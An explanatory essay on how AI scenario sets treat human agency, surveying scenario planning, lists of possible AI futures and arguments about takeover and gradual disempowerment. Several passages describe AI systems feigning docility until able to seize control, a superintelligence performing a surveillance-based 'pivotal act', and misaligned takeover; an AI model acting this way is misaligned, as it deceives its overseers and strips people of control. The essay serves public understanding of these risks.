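# Human Agency During the AI Transition: What Scenarios for Advanced AI Say About Whose Choices Matter

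## Scenario sets, the transition period and human agency

Researchers, think tanks and government bodies disagree widely about where advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will lead. Some expect progress to stall within a few years. Others expect systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task, with results anywhere from great prosperity to human extinction. Because nobody can settle the matter in advance, many of these writers produce scenario sets, which describe several futures for the reader to consider together.

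The scenario sets differ in how much human agency they allow, meaning how much deliberate human choices change which future comes about. In some sets, a decision by one company or two governments leads to a different future, while in others commercial competition or technical facts mostly determine what happens and people adapt.

### Forecasts, scenarios and scenario sets

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability, such as "AI will do most office work by 2035, with 40 percent probability." A scenario is an account of how events could unfold, and its author need not think it likely. *The Use of Scenarios*, a text from the Hudson Institute, which the American strategist Herman Kahn helped to found, describes scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that could plausibly lead to some situation.

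The term "scenario" also has looser uses than this. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) note that it can mean either a future state of the world or the developments that lead there. They also apply it to predictive work, though they acknowledge that Kahn would have objected. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) sets out a narrower sense, in which only stories about alternative futures qualify. The narrow sense is more useful for questions of agency, because a story has to show who was in control at each stage or explain why nobody was, while a bare end state ("AI systems run the economy in 2060") leaves out who might have prevented it.

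When two scenarios in a set share an opening and diverge at a single event, a reader can see what difference the author thinks that event makes. A single probability does not allow this comparison. An estimate of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe already includes a guess about what governments will do, and the reader cannot separate that guess from the estimate.

Börjeson and colleagues sort scenario studies by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo match these questions with predictive, explorative and normative thinking. An explorative set describes possible futures, welcome or not. A normative scenario starts from an outcome its author wants and works out the steps towards it, so it amounts to a recommendation. Confusing the two leads to mistakes, particularly about agency. For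 example, a scenario written to show how an AI treaty could work has to assume that the treaty works, so the treaty's success in the scenario is not evidence that governments would sign one.

Building an explorative set takes a good deal of judgement. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built one for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025 under the title *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its staff began with 25 factors that might shape the course of AI and cut them to nine yes-or-no conditions, which allow 512 combinations. They threw out the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest by similarity into about ten storylines, and revised these with the help of some 20 outside experts. They considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it. They also left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable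 models exist without large-scale misuse, explaining that such futures are not unlikely but matter less for policy. Readers therefore can't infer how probable a bad ending is from the number of bad endings in a set like this.

People who have to act on a set of scenarios often look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably in many futures rather than best in one. They may also agree in advance on triggers, which are observable events that would lead them to change course.

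### Where scenario planning came from

Kahn worked from 1948 to 1961 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, where he mainly studied nuclear war. There were almost no past cases to study, so the Hudson Institute text recommends scenarios as "artificial 'case histories'", and as a way to force analysts into details they would otherwise avoid. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell then adapted the method for business. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the company's scenarios, two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in an exercise that Kahn led at Hudson in 1967. At that time, Shell planned from six-year forecasts of steady expansion. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts, which assume that tomorrow will resemble today, are dangerous because they are so often right and then fail at major shifts, when a company needs them most.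 In September 1972 his team showed Shell's top managers a set of futures in which oil supply broke down around 1975. The break came in the autumn of 1973. Wack did not claim to have foreseen the date, and said the aim was to change how managers pictured reality. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise said that prediction was never really the aim.

*Ghost in a Shell* describes Shell's scenarios as tools of persuasion as well as planning. Shell took them to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from the oil-exporting countries, and over time used them to promote a future in which multinational oil companies kept a leading place. AI scenarios can also serve both purposes, since an author who hopes to change policy has a reason to write futures in which policy changes the outcome.

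### Terms for advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of them, so two people can agree about everything a system does but disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. In a plateau, progress stalls before systems match people across most work.

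An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research, with each better system speeding up the research that produces the next. The strength of this feedback loop is disputed. The Centre for Future Generations treats AI research as automated once AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. It defines a discontinuous take-off as a developer going from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month. That would leave legislatures and treaty negotiators very little time to respond, so much of the argument about agency depends on how fast the loop runs.

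Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. The Centre uses a stricter test, scalable alignment, which requires a known method that reliably gives AI systems their developer's goals even when the systems are too capable for humans to provide accurate feedback. The test doesn't specify who the developer is, so an AI that faithfully serves a small group would pass, and the rest of humanity might have no say.

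If alignment fails, one possible result is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals people did not intend gain decisive control. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step, without any seizure of power, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. In a handover, also called a "handoff", people deliberately pass important decisions to AI systems. Any of these may end in lock-in, a state of affairs that later choices cannot change. Lock-in need not be bad, and some authors would welcome a permanent safeguard against tyranny or extinction, but it ends people's agency over whatever is locked in.

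### When the transition starts and ends

The transition period starts when AI begins to substantially change the pace of research or the economy, and ends when the long-term outcome is largely settled. Both points are vague, and where an author places them can determine the conclusion about human agency before any argument is made.

Whose choices seem to matter in a scenario depends partly on which years an analyst studies, even when the events are the same. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI systems take over most of the research at one company in 2029. In 2031 its directors let those systems design and supervise their own successors, and nobody later manages to reverse the decision. Customers get the resulting products in 2032. By 2035 unemployment has risen and legislatures pass laws on who may run such systems. An analyst who studies the years from 2029 to 2031 finds that a few directors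 decided everything, with no say for the public. An analyst who starts in 2035, when the economy visibly changes, finds many legislators at work, but the central question was settled four years earlier. An analyst who starts in 2026 finds that governments and voters also had a role, because they had three years in which to license the company's research before AI systems took it over.

Real authors differ in the same way. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed and when it begins to change society. In the invented case, these happen in 2029, 2032 and 2035. They also note that AI systems already help to write code and design experiments for AI development, so under a broad definition the transition period has already begun.

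If the transition period is defined as lasting until the outcome is settled, then "human choices matter during the transition and not afterwards" is true whatever happens. To make it a real claim, an author has to name an event that ends the period, such as a handover or a binding treaty, and argue that later choices could not undo its effects.

### Four questions to put to every set

Sets built in different ways become easier to compare when the reader puts the same four questions to each:

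1. Who acts: laboratories, governments, publics or AI systems?
2. When can they act, and what closes the opportunity?
3. What does their choice change?
4. Can anyone undo it?

A few people usually make the choices in a scenario, so "humanity" is rarely a good answer to the question of who acts. Some choices change only when the ending arrives or who profits along the way.

Two of the nine conditions in the Centre for Future Generations' set show how much the answers can differ. One is a multilateral safety agreement in which at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, bind themselves to restrict AI models above some threshold. Governments make this choice, and they must make it before a developer crosses the threshold if they want to prevent such models rather than contain them. The choice changes who may build the most powerful systems, or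 whether anyone may. Governments can withdraw later, with some damage to their diplomatic relations.

The other condition is the public release of a very powerful model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter it. A single company can do this at any time after training. The Centre expects such a release to radically raise the probability of large-scale misuse and to limit how far any one developer can pull ahead. Nobody can undo it, because deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies. A scenario decided by a release therefore leaves people much less room to change their minds than one decided by a treaty, even if both count as "human choice".

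### Branch points: choices and facts

A branch point is a place where a scenario divides. The Hudson Institute text refers to "branching points dependent upon critical choices", but many branches in AI scenarios depend on facts about the world that nobody chooses. For example, governments can decide whether to sign a treaty or fund research on aligning a superintelligence, but they cannot decide whether a workable alignment method exists. A reader can test whether a branch depends on a choice by holding everything else in the story fixed and asking whether some person or body in it could have done otherwise.

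Many cases depend on both human effort and facts that people can't change. For example, the Centre's condition on alignment is that a method "is known", which requires both that a method exists and that someone looked hard enough to find it. A scenario set that presents this as a coin toss will make people seem more helpless than they are, while one that presents it purely as a matter of effort will overstate their control.

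One person's choice can also be a fact that someone else has to prepare for. Wack separated real uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, and whose consequences are still to come. For example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can expect something extraordinary downstream at Rishikesh within two days. Although Iran had a choice, Wack put its government's policy in much the same category, as something for Shell to prepare for. His team worked out that Iran's reserves would shrink relative to production, concluded that its rulers would push for higher prices and perhaps lower output, and remarked that they would do the same in Iran's place.

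In a race between AI laboratories, each laboratory has to take its rival's decision to press on as given, but a government with power over both, or the two laboratories negotiating together, can treat that decision as a choice. Some of the disagreement over whether a race is inevitable arises because authors write from different positions, and asking who is acting usually shows which position an author has taken.

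### Three claims about agency

"The future is still up to us" can mean at least three things. It can mean that people could change the outcome, a causal claim that an author can defend with a model or with a story that branches on a decision. It can mean that people probably will change the outcome, a prediction about behaviour for which forecasts and the record of past conduct are more useful. Or it can mean that people will remain in charge afterwards, which depends on what the world looks like once the transition is over.

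Shell's experience shows that people who are able to act on a warning may not do so. After the 1972 presentations, Wack's team believed it had won over a large share of the managers. Within months it found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. These managers had a warning, the authority to respond and a financial interest in doing so. This is one insider's recollection of one company, so the proportion cannot be applied elsewhere, but it is evidence against assuming that people will make a choice because it is available and someone has pointed it out.

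Whether people stay in charge is separate from both of the other claims. In a handover, people change the outcome by deciding to stop making decisions. In a plateau caused by a technical obstacle, people still run the world at the end, but not because of any choice they made.

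## Lists of possible futures, from plateau to transcendence

The simplest way to make a scenario set is to think of possible futures and write them down. The method needs no model, game or survey, and it suits very distant futures, for which nobody has data. It also lets each author choose what distinguishes the futures, and that choice affects how much room the list leaves for human agency.

### How the authors made their lists

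In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) started from the long-run growth of technology. He proposed a Technological Completion Conjecture, which states that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He grouped scenarios into four families according to what could happen to this growth. In extinction, humanity dies out. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers repeatedly. In plateau, technology levels off not far above its present level. In posthumanity, technology develops until it fundamentally changes the human condition.

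If the conjecture is true, research funding can change which capabilities people develop first but not which ones they eventually develop. People would still decide how to use them. Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false, either because some capability is unattainable however hard people try or because people never develop one that they could have.

Recurrent collapse leaves people no role almost by definition. If advanced civilisations had a realistic chance of counteracting the cause of collapse, one would eventually do so and the cycle would end. For the cycle to continue, the cause must bring down every civilisation, never kill the whole species, and be impossible for anyone to fix. Bostrom expects even a cycle lasting many millennia to stop eventually.

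The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* sets out twelve outcomes in a chapter that, according to the study guide SuperSummary, is about what kind of future people want and why. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, he objected to people asking what *will* happen, as if the future were something to wait for. He also drew up a table showing whether humans exist, are safe and are in control in each outcome.

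*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes each of the twelve scenarios in one line, and the descriptions show why separate questions were needed. Humans no longer exist in three of them: AI systems get rid of them (Conquerors), AI systems replace them so gracefully that people regard them as worthy children (Descendants), or humanity destroys itself before it builds a superintelligence (Self-destruction). In four others, humans appear to stay in charge. They confine a superintelligence and exploit it (Enslaved God), ban the research through a surveillance state in which most people have no share of control (1984), return to pre-technological life (Reversion), or abolish property and live on a guaranteed income alongside cyborgs and uploads, which are minds copied into computers (Egalitarian Utopia). In the remaining five, people live with a superintelligence they do not control. It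 rules openly (Benevolent Dictator), helps in secret (Protector God), blocks the creation of rivals and otherwise interferes little (Gatekeeper), respects everyone's property (Libertarian Utopia), or keeps some people much as a zoo keeps animals, so that they may be safe but control nothing (Zookeeper).

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sorts possible futures into five worlds using three yes-or-no questions. If AI progress stalls, the result is AI-Fizzle. If it doesn't, civilisation either continues in recognisable form or gives way to something else, and either result can be good or bad for people. The recognisable worlds are Futurama (good) and AI-Dystopia (bad), and the unrecognisable ones are Singularia (good) and Paperclipalypse (bad). The format comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo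 described five worlds, each corresponding to a different answer to open mathematical questions. Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities for their worlds, though others have since supplied some.

*60+ Possible Futures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is presented as a brainstorm. The compiler invited readers to propose additions and accepted those that did not overlap much with existing entries and that the compiler considered at least 0.01 percent likely. The entries range from a treaty limiting computing power to sabotage by aliens. The compiler offered the list partly as a "menu of options", which implies that someone is able to choose among these futures.

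*Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) arranges ten futures in a tree. Six questions lead to eight of them, and the other two branch directly from the present: Misuse Doom, in which somebody uses AI to end the world, and Butlerian Jihad, named after the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*, in which people stop the development of superintelligence.

### Plateau

In AI-Fizzle, the cost of data and computing rises so steeply with performance that people remain the better choice for most jobs. In Borretti's version, Enduring Complementarity, AI remains better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Some workers lose their jobs, but there is no mass unemployment, and many people move into managing. *60+ Possible Futures* adds worlds in which AGI is too hard for humans to design or takes too much energy to run.

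These authors mostly treat human conduct as irrelevant to whether AI plateaus, since the obstacle is technical. Aaronson and Barak accordingly think regulation matters little if AI fizzles. But they note that many people would argue nuclear power fell short of its promise for social and political reasons, and they wonder whether AI could also fizzle "by political fiat".

Bostrom considered a permanent plateau unlikely because a halt near the present level would break several long trends. He calculated, for example, that the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100 if its economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century. Technical difficulty would only slow progress if people can split the work into feasible steps. A permanent barrier would need something like a hugely complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody can build by trial and error or test in parts. But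 this argument covers thousands of years, so AI could still stall for 40 years, which would matter a great deal to anyone alive now.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, looked at the nearer future in *From AGI to ASI*. They think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human level, at least if groups of AI systems count as well as single ones. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large organisations of human experts.

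Suppose that every individual system stalls at the human level while computing continues to grow. They estimate that each year computing per dollar of hardware grows about 1.5 times, spending on computing about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Together these give 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. After a few years at that rate, developers could run perhaps millions of human-level systems. Developers could copy each system with everything it had learned, speed it up, and share one copy's experience with the rest. The copies could then divide up a large problem as a company's staff do, and the group might surpass any human organisation even though none of its members was a genius. AI would therefore stop at human level only if individual systems stalled and large groups of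 them gained little from their size.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that many copies would make a more capable group. Genewein and colleagues leave open which kinds of task a group could handle in this way, and growth in computing might slow before this is known. The argument also applies only to a stall at human level. AI-Fizzle and Enduring Complementarity describe a stall below that level, where there are no human-level systems to copy, so the argument rules out neither.

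Even if the best AI systems never improved again, people would have to decide what to do with very cheap machine labour. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if hardware and algorithms keep improving. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

### Civilisation continues, for better or worse

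Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions. In both, AI changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In Futurama it remains a tool, does expert work cheaply and helps reduce poverty. In AI-Dystopia it extends surveillance, enriches a tiny elite and puts many people out of work. Since the technology is much the same, most of the difference has to come from how people use it. Aaronson and Barak recommend antitrust and open-science rules to keep power from concentrating, and suggest that some AI systems might go through trials before mass release, as drugs do.

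They also concede that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia, just as people already disagree about the present. Sorting worlds into good and bad therefore involves a judgement about whose losses count, and two readers could agree on every event and still classify the same future differently.

In Borretti's harsher Permanent Underclass scenario, AI falls short of superintelligence but automates almost all jobs. All income then comes from owning capital or from welfare, and the wealth people hold when this happens permanently sets their place in life. Borretti expects rent-seekers to capture most of the gains unless there is a reform in the tradition of Henry George, the economist who wanted to tax land values. A legislature could pass such a reform, but Borretti's tree has no branch for it, so readers who look only at the diagram will miss one of the scenario's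 larger choices.

### Deliberate halt

When people choose to stop short of AGI, their conduct is decisive by definition. *60+ Possible Futures* contains 22 futures without AGI, and in ten of them people or their tools prevent it. In some of the ten, a treaty, a world surveillance state or a tax on catastrophic risk stops AGI. In another, governments regulate AI to protect jobs and prevent discrimination, which makes research unprofitable as a side effect. In another, a less advanced AI causes a disaster and the survivors never build one again.

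A halt also has to last. Bostrom's conjecture implies that if research continues in every other field, banned capabilities such as superintelligence should eventually arrive too, perhaps by an indirect route that has become easy. This may be why Tegmark's two human-led halts are so severe, one relying on a surveillance state and the other giving up modern technology altogether. In Borretti's tree, a failed ban leads back to the start, where the same questions come up again.

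Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence. Most concern data, resources or the difficulty of research, and only one is a deliberate slowdown. They consider a slowdown plausible, particularly after an accident or a public backlash, but doubt that rival countries would coordinate well enough to sustain it.

### Rule by a few

In Borretti's World State, a single superintelligence takes over the world. It reliably does what its operator wants, so everything afterwards depends on the operator's character. *60+ Possible Futures* has three similar entries, in which a small group at an AI company, the American government or the Chinese government ends up in charge.

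The operator's choices are almost the only ones that matter here. Aaronson and Barak describe part of the mechanism in AI-Dystopia, where AI takes away people's ability to refuse or subvert orders. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to carry out their instructions. An obedient AI that can do their work removes that check. The wider public can affect this outcome mainly beforehand, while the future ruler still depends on other people's labour and consent.

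### Benevolent rule by AI

In Borretti's Singleton scenario, developers align a superintelligence to an impersonal set of values instead of to an operator. The AI first performs what LessWrong writers call a pivotal act, a single intervention that prevents anyone from building a rival. Borretti describes this as putting everyone under constant surveillance and destroying all the specialised chips. After that, human conduct is almost irrelevant, and the AI's values determine how people live. The AI might do nothing except prevent dangerous AI, or its values might lead to outcomes its makers never intended. Borretti imagines one that counts all species' welfare equally and concludes that insects are a better use of matter than people.

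The outcome therefore depends on the values the developers give the AI, and they may get only one attempt. In one entry in *60+ Possible Futures*, an AI spreads the values of 2027 across the universe after people have come to regret them. Borretti also doubts that good values would stay fixed over the millions or billions of years in which such a system might modify itself.

Several authors separate being in control from feeling in control. The AI in Tegmark's Protector God scenario intervenes only in ways that preserve people's sense of directing their own lives, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. People living under it would report having plenty of agency. Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 34 futures on two separate axes, how much control humans keep and how well they fare, so that a comfortable life under AI rule isn't confused with self-government. Most of the 34 involve giving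 up control, though that count doesn't indicate how likely such futures are.

### Merger and succession

Bostrom points out that *Homo sapiens* could disappear by dying out or by changing into something else. *60+ Possible Futures* includes scenarios in which brain implants improve steadily until people themselves become the AGI, connected brains form a single mind, or AI descendants replace the original humans while most people feel good about it. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) tells a story of succession in which an android called Tóngzhì works with its makers to redesign itself, outgrows its body and seems about to merge with the biosphere. It is inclined to live in peace with everyone else.

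The entries about implants and AI descendants describe no moment of decision. The outcome comes from millions of individual choices, such as accepting an implant, and each one hardly affects it. This is also a common worry about gradual disempowerment.

This family is hard to place on the lists. When the physicist John Preskill asked Aaronson and Barak where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson answered that it probably belonged inside Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one sees such a life as heaven, hell or neither.

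### Extinction

The lists differ most on the role of human conduct when the outcome is extinction. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) says that how people handle new technologies may well determine whether humanity has a future. In a later paper, Bostrom adds that the greatest risks come from human activity, since the species has survived volcanoes and meteors for tens of thousands of years. Borretti's Misuse Doom scenario also depends on people, but they need not intend a disaster. A legitimate laboratory that alters pathogens to study them could use AI to run many more experiments, and one of those experiments could start a pandemic.

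In Paperclipalypse, a hostile or indifferent superintelligence wipes out humanity. If almost anyone with a few billion dollars can build one, Aaronson and Barak think little could prevent this except a worldwide ban backed by military force. Ordinary regulation might delay it by a few years. If the world were heading for Singularia instead, they think regulation would be unnecessary, except perhaps to speed things up.

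Both conclusions take the ending as given, so they leave out the most valuable thing a rule could do, which is to change the ending. Suppose a safety requirement turned a future that would have been Paperclipalypse into Singularia. A reader who considered each ending separately would still judge regulation unnecessary in Singularia and useless in Paperclipalypse, even though the requirement had saved everyone. Aaronson and Barak allow for such a case when they say that Singularia's AI systems might be benevolent through careful design or through luck.

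How much the design matters depends on how rare harmless goals are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who advocates shutting down advanced AI development, argued in the comments that an AI might have thousands of different desires and still leave no place for humans, because very few sets of goals are best satisfied by people living happily. If so, developers have very little room for error. Barak, who like Yudkowsky had no experimental evidence, replied that even a very intelligent AI would face an uncertain future and so have reason to conserve other forms of life, which would give developers more room.

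### Which of Borretti's questions people decide

Borretti's tree is explicit enough to check, fork by fork, whether anyone in the story could have done otherwise.

| Question | What decides it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Do we reach superintelligence? | Both | Its difficulty is a fact; how much people invest is a choice |
| Do we solve alignment? | Both | A workable method may not exist; people choose how hard to look and how long to wait |
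| What kind of alignment? | People | Developers, or whoever governs them, choose between obedience to an operator and impersonal values |
| How severe is the takeoff? | Facts | The AI has values that nobody chose, and they happen to be deadly or tolerable |
| How many superintelligences? | Both | The leader's technical advantage matters, and so do decisions to share, merge or break up projects |
| Do we automate almost all jobs without superintelligence? | Both | AI must be able to do the work, and employers and legislatures must let it |

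People's choices fully determine only the kind of alignment, and only if both kinds are technically possible. If developers could achieve only obedience to an operator, technical limits would settle this question too. The entry for takeoff severity is also open to dispute, because Aaronson and Barak suggest that AI systems might treat people well as a by-product of their human origins. If so, a developer's choice of training material could improve the odds of good treatment even if alignment failed.

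The answers show which pairs of futures people can choose between. Once alignment has failed, it is a matter of luck whether the AI kills everyone, as in Classic Doom, or leaves for another star, as in Orion's Arm. People can affect that result only by acting earlier, either by working on alignment or by not building the system. A handful of people at one company could choose between the Singleton and the World State by deciding whom the AI should serve.

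The first answer also depends on how Borretti drew the tree. He gave an international ban its own branch outside the six questions, so "Do we reach superintelligence?" mostly covers whether progress fizzles out. If the ban were one of the answers to that question, people would have much more influence over the answer. The tree leads from impersonal values directly to a single ruling AI. It leaves out a world with several such systems and a world where governments forbid the pivotal act.

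### Different causes under the same label

The main objection to sorting futures by outcome is that it groups worlds with different causes under one name. *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, another post on the same forum, uses the entry "No ASI" both for a humanity that chooses not to build superintelligence and for one that cannot. These worlds may look alike from outside, but they need different policies. If a treaty is holding superintelligence back, governments must continue inspections and enforcement, which would be unnecessary if superintelligence were impossible. A government that mistakenly believed it was impossible could let the treaty lapse.

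How Tegmark's twelve outcomes are grouped matters a great deal. SuperSummary divides them into peaceful coexistence, extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. Innovation Vista, another site that summarises the book, groups them by cause and separates a superintelligence that people force to cooperate from one that is friendly. It also splits prevention into cases where an AI blocks the technology, a human state bans it, people deliberately forget it, or people have no incentive to build it. The last is Egalitarian Utopia, whose name and description suggest a choice about property rather than about AI.

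*60+ Possible Futures* avoids part of the problem by sorting its no-AGI worlds by cause, with separate headings for prevention, extinction and taking a different path. It sorts the worlds with AGI by outcome, so the heading "in which we die" covers both an AI with the wrong goals and an obedient AI in the hands of a murderous person. Better alignment would prevent only the first of these disasters.

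Sorting by outcome is still reasonable for Tegmark's purpose, since people can say which world they would like without knowing how to reach it, but it works less well for deciding what to do. Aaronson and Barak said that they were sketching extreme cases, that the real future might be a mixture or something they had not described, and that humanity could move from one of their worlds to another. People cannot move between Impagliazzo's worlds, because which one is real is already a mathematical fact that they can only discover.

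A fixed list of AI worlds leaves out how later choices could move people from one world to another. A country in AI-Dystopia could break up its monopolies and become more like Futurama, but Paperclipalypse is irreversible. People may also misjudge which world they are in, because Aaronson and Barak's hostile AI systems pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to act. Until then, Paperclipalypse looks like Futurama, and the light regulation that suits Futurama would leave people unprepared.

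## Arguments about when human choices stop mattering

Writers disagree about whether and how people will lose control of the future. Some expect AI systems to seize it suddenly, and others expect machines to replace people gradually. A third group thinks ordinary institutions will keep people in charge, as they did with electricity and cars, and a fourth thinks competition has already left nobody with much choice. These views put the end of human agency at very different dates, so they imply different amounts of time to act.

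### A short window, then lock-in

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for about two decades, thinks human choices will abruptly stop mattering. *The Problem* (2025) argues that AI progress will not stop at human level, since transistors switch far faster than neurons fire and developers can add more of them. It also argues that a system that can finish long, complicated projects must keep working towards a result despite obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent spoils its plan. Developers cannot reliably determine what that result will be with present training methods. MIRI concludes that a system much more capable than people, pursuing a result nobody intended, would outcompete them for resources and control.

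MIRI compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured only reproduction, yet it produced people who like sweet and fatty food, a taste that served them well until they invented junk food. Similarly, training rewards behaviour that developers can observe, and may produce a system whose goals match the developers' wishes only under training conditions. MIRI doubts that testing would show whether this has happened, because a system with no real chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that has a chance, and behaving well until then is an obvious strategy.

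On this account, people's only decision is whether anyone builds a superintelligence, and they lose it as soon as somebody does. MIRI thinks that moment is hard to predict, so it rejects waiting for clearer evidence. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively in the near term. A careful company that stops by itself does not stop a less careful one from continuing. MIRI therefore wants governments to create an international "off switch". They would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and decide in advance who gives the order to shut down.

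MIRI also claims that AI far surpasses people at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objected that this has typically taken up to ten years, though often only a few. Another participant conceded that the wording was exaggerated, but defended the point that skilled people are nowhere near the limit of possible ability. Even a few years would matter, because AI systems might then do damage that everyone notices while they are still weak enough to stop.

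The cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman expects that. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he argued that bad things can happen without causing extinction, and that each one gives people a chance to stop. Shapira answered that he could not see anyone at the AI companies with a button to press. Korman suggested that a rival company might raise the alarm and the American president might then order a drone strike.

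In his Hinton Lectures, delivered in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano gave reasons to doubt that such a late rescue would work. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In the takeover he envisions, anyone trying to stop the AI systems, even the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

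Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes for much better odds because he does not expect them to go that fast, but he calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He warns that any figure is a subjective opinion, since he has no quantitative model and no similar past events to count. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his estimates from two months earlier of 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three.

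He clearly claims that speed is a choice and that the risk depends heavily on it, but the difference between his 50 and 15 percent estimates doesn't measure how much of the risk people control. The 50 percent estimate is for maximum speed and has no date, while the 15 percent estimate covers three years and allows for whatever precautions he expected. He also made the September estimates before AI systems produced what he considers a decade's worth of mathematics in a single month.

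Christiano argues that a late shutdown would be hard in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the newsletter thezvi (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. A company that stops using a dangerous system still possesses it, he says, and security at the leading laboratories is weak enough that somebody could steal the system, or the techniques for building it, while the company waited. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, adds that the company would then be in a close race with a thief even less able to proceed safely.

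Christiano considers present methods of risk assessment immature, so the company might also notice the danger too late. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that he expects people to find large parts of AI development so hard to follow that they will need AI systems to check other AI systems. He said in the second lecture that anyone who gives up advanced AI while rivals keep using it also runs a risk, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

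Korman's rescuers therefore depend on earlier preparation. A shutdown order in a crisis might succeed if a company has secured its systems and a government knows what to look for. Without those preparations, the same order could hand the technology to someone else. Christiano wants developers to slow down now so that people can stop later. People who disagree about a halt can still agree on preparing for one, because an off switch leaves the decision open. In *Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, Bayesian Investor strongly supports MIRI's off switch but thinks a long halt would be expensive and risky.

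In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) expect people to lose several opportunities to shape the future, and they discuss other dangers besides takeover. They argue that once AI can do research, the world might go through a century of technological progress in a decade, while courts, parliaments and treaty talks continue at their usual speed. If the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Leaders would have to decide at that pace who commands automated armies, what legal standing digital minds have and who may claim resources in space, and whoever acted first might settle these questions permanently.

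MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many such problems can be left until superintelligent advisers can help, but some will be settled before then. For example, a group that used early AI to seize a government would also decide whom the later AI advised. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives another reason not to treat alignment as the whole problem. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, including cheaper ways to build dangerous technologies, and that this danger remains even if no AI system escapes control.

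### Influence that drains away

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slower failure alongside a sudden one. In the slower one, AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure, which is often a poor substitute for what people want. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, without making anyone safer. As institutions hand more work to systems that pursue such measures, people find it harder to see what is happening or to correct it, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence over events. The post's second half is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and Christiano's 2026 lectures are closer to that half.

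Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed the slow version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Votes and laws also push them to do so, but firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do all this work, that need disappears, and so does much of the pressure on institutions to treat people well.

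Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. As more firms do this, wages fall and people have less influence over what the economy produces, because much of that influence comes from spending their income. They need not become poorer at first. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and household spending directs 70 of them. Later it produces 1,000 and households direct 140. People can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 percent to 14 percent. Governments and AI-run businesses direct the rest, perhaps towards more data centres.

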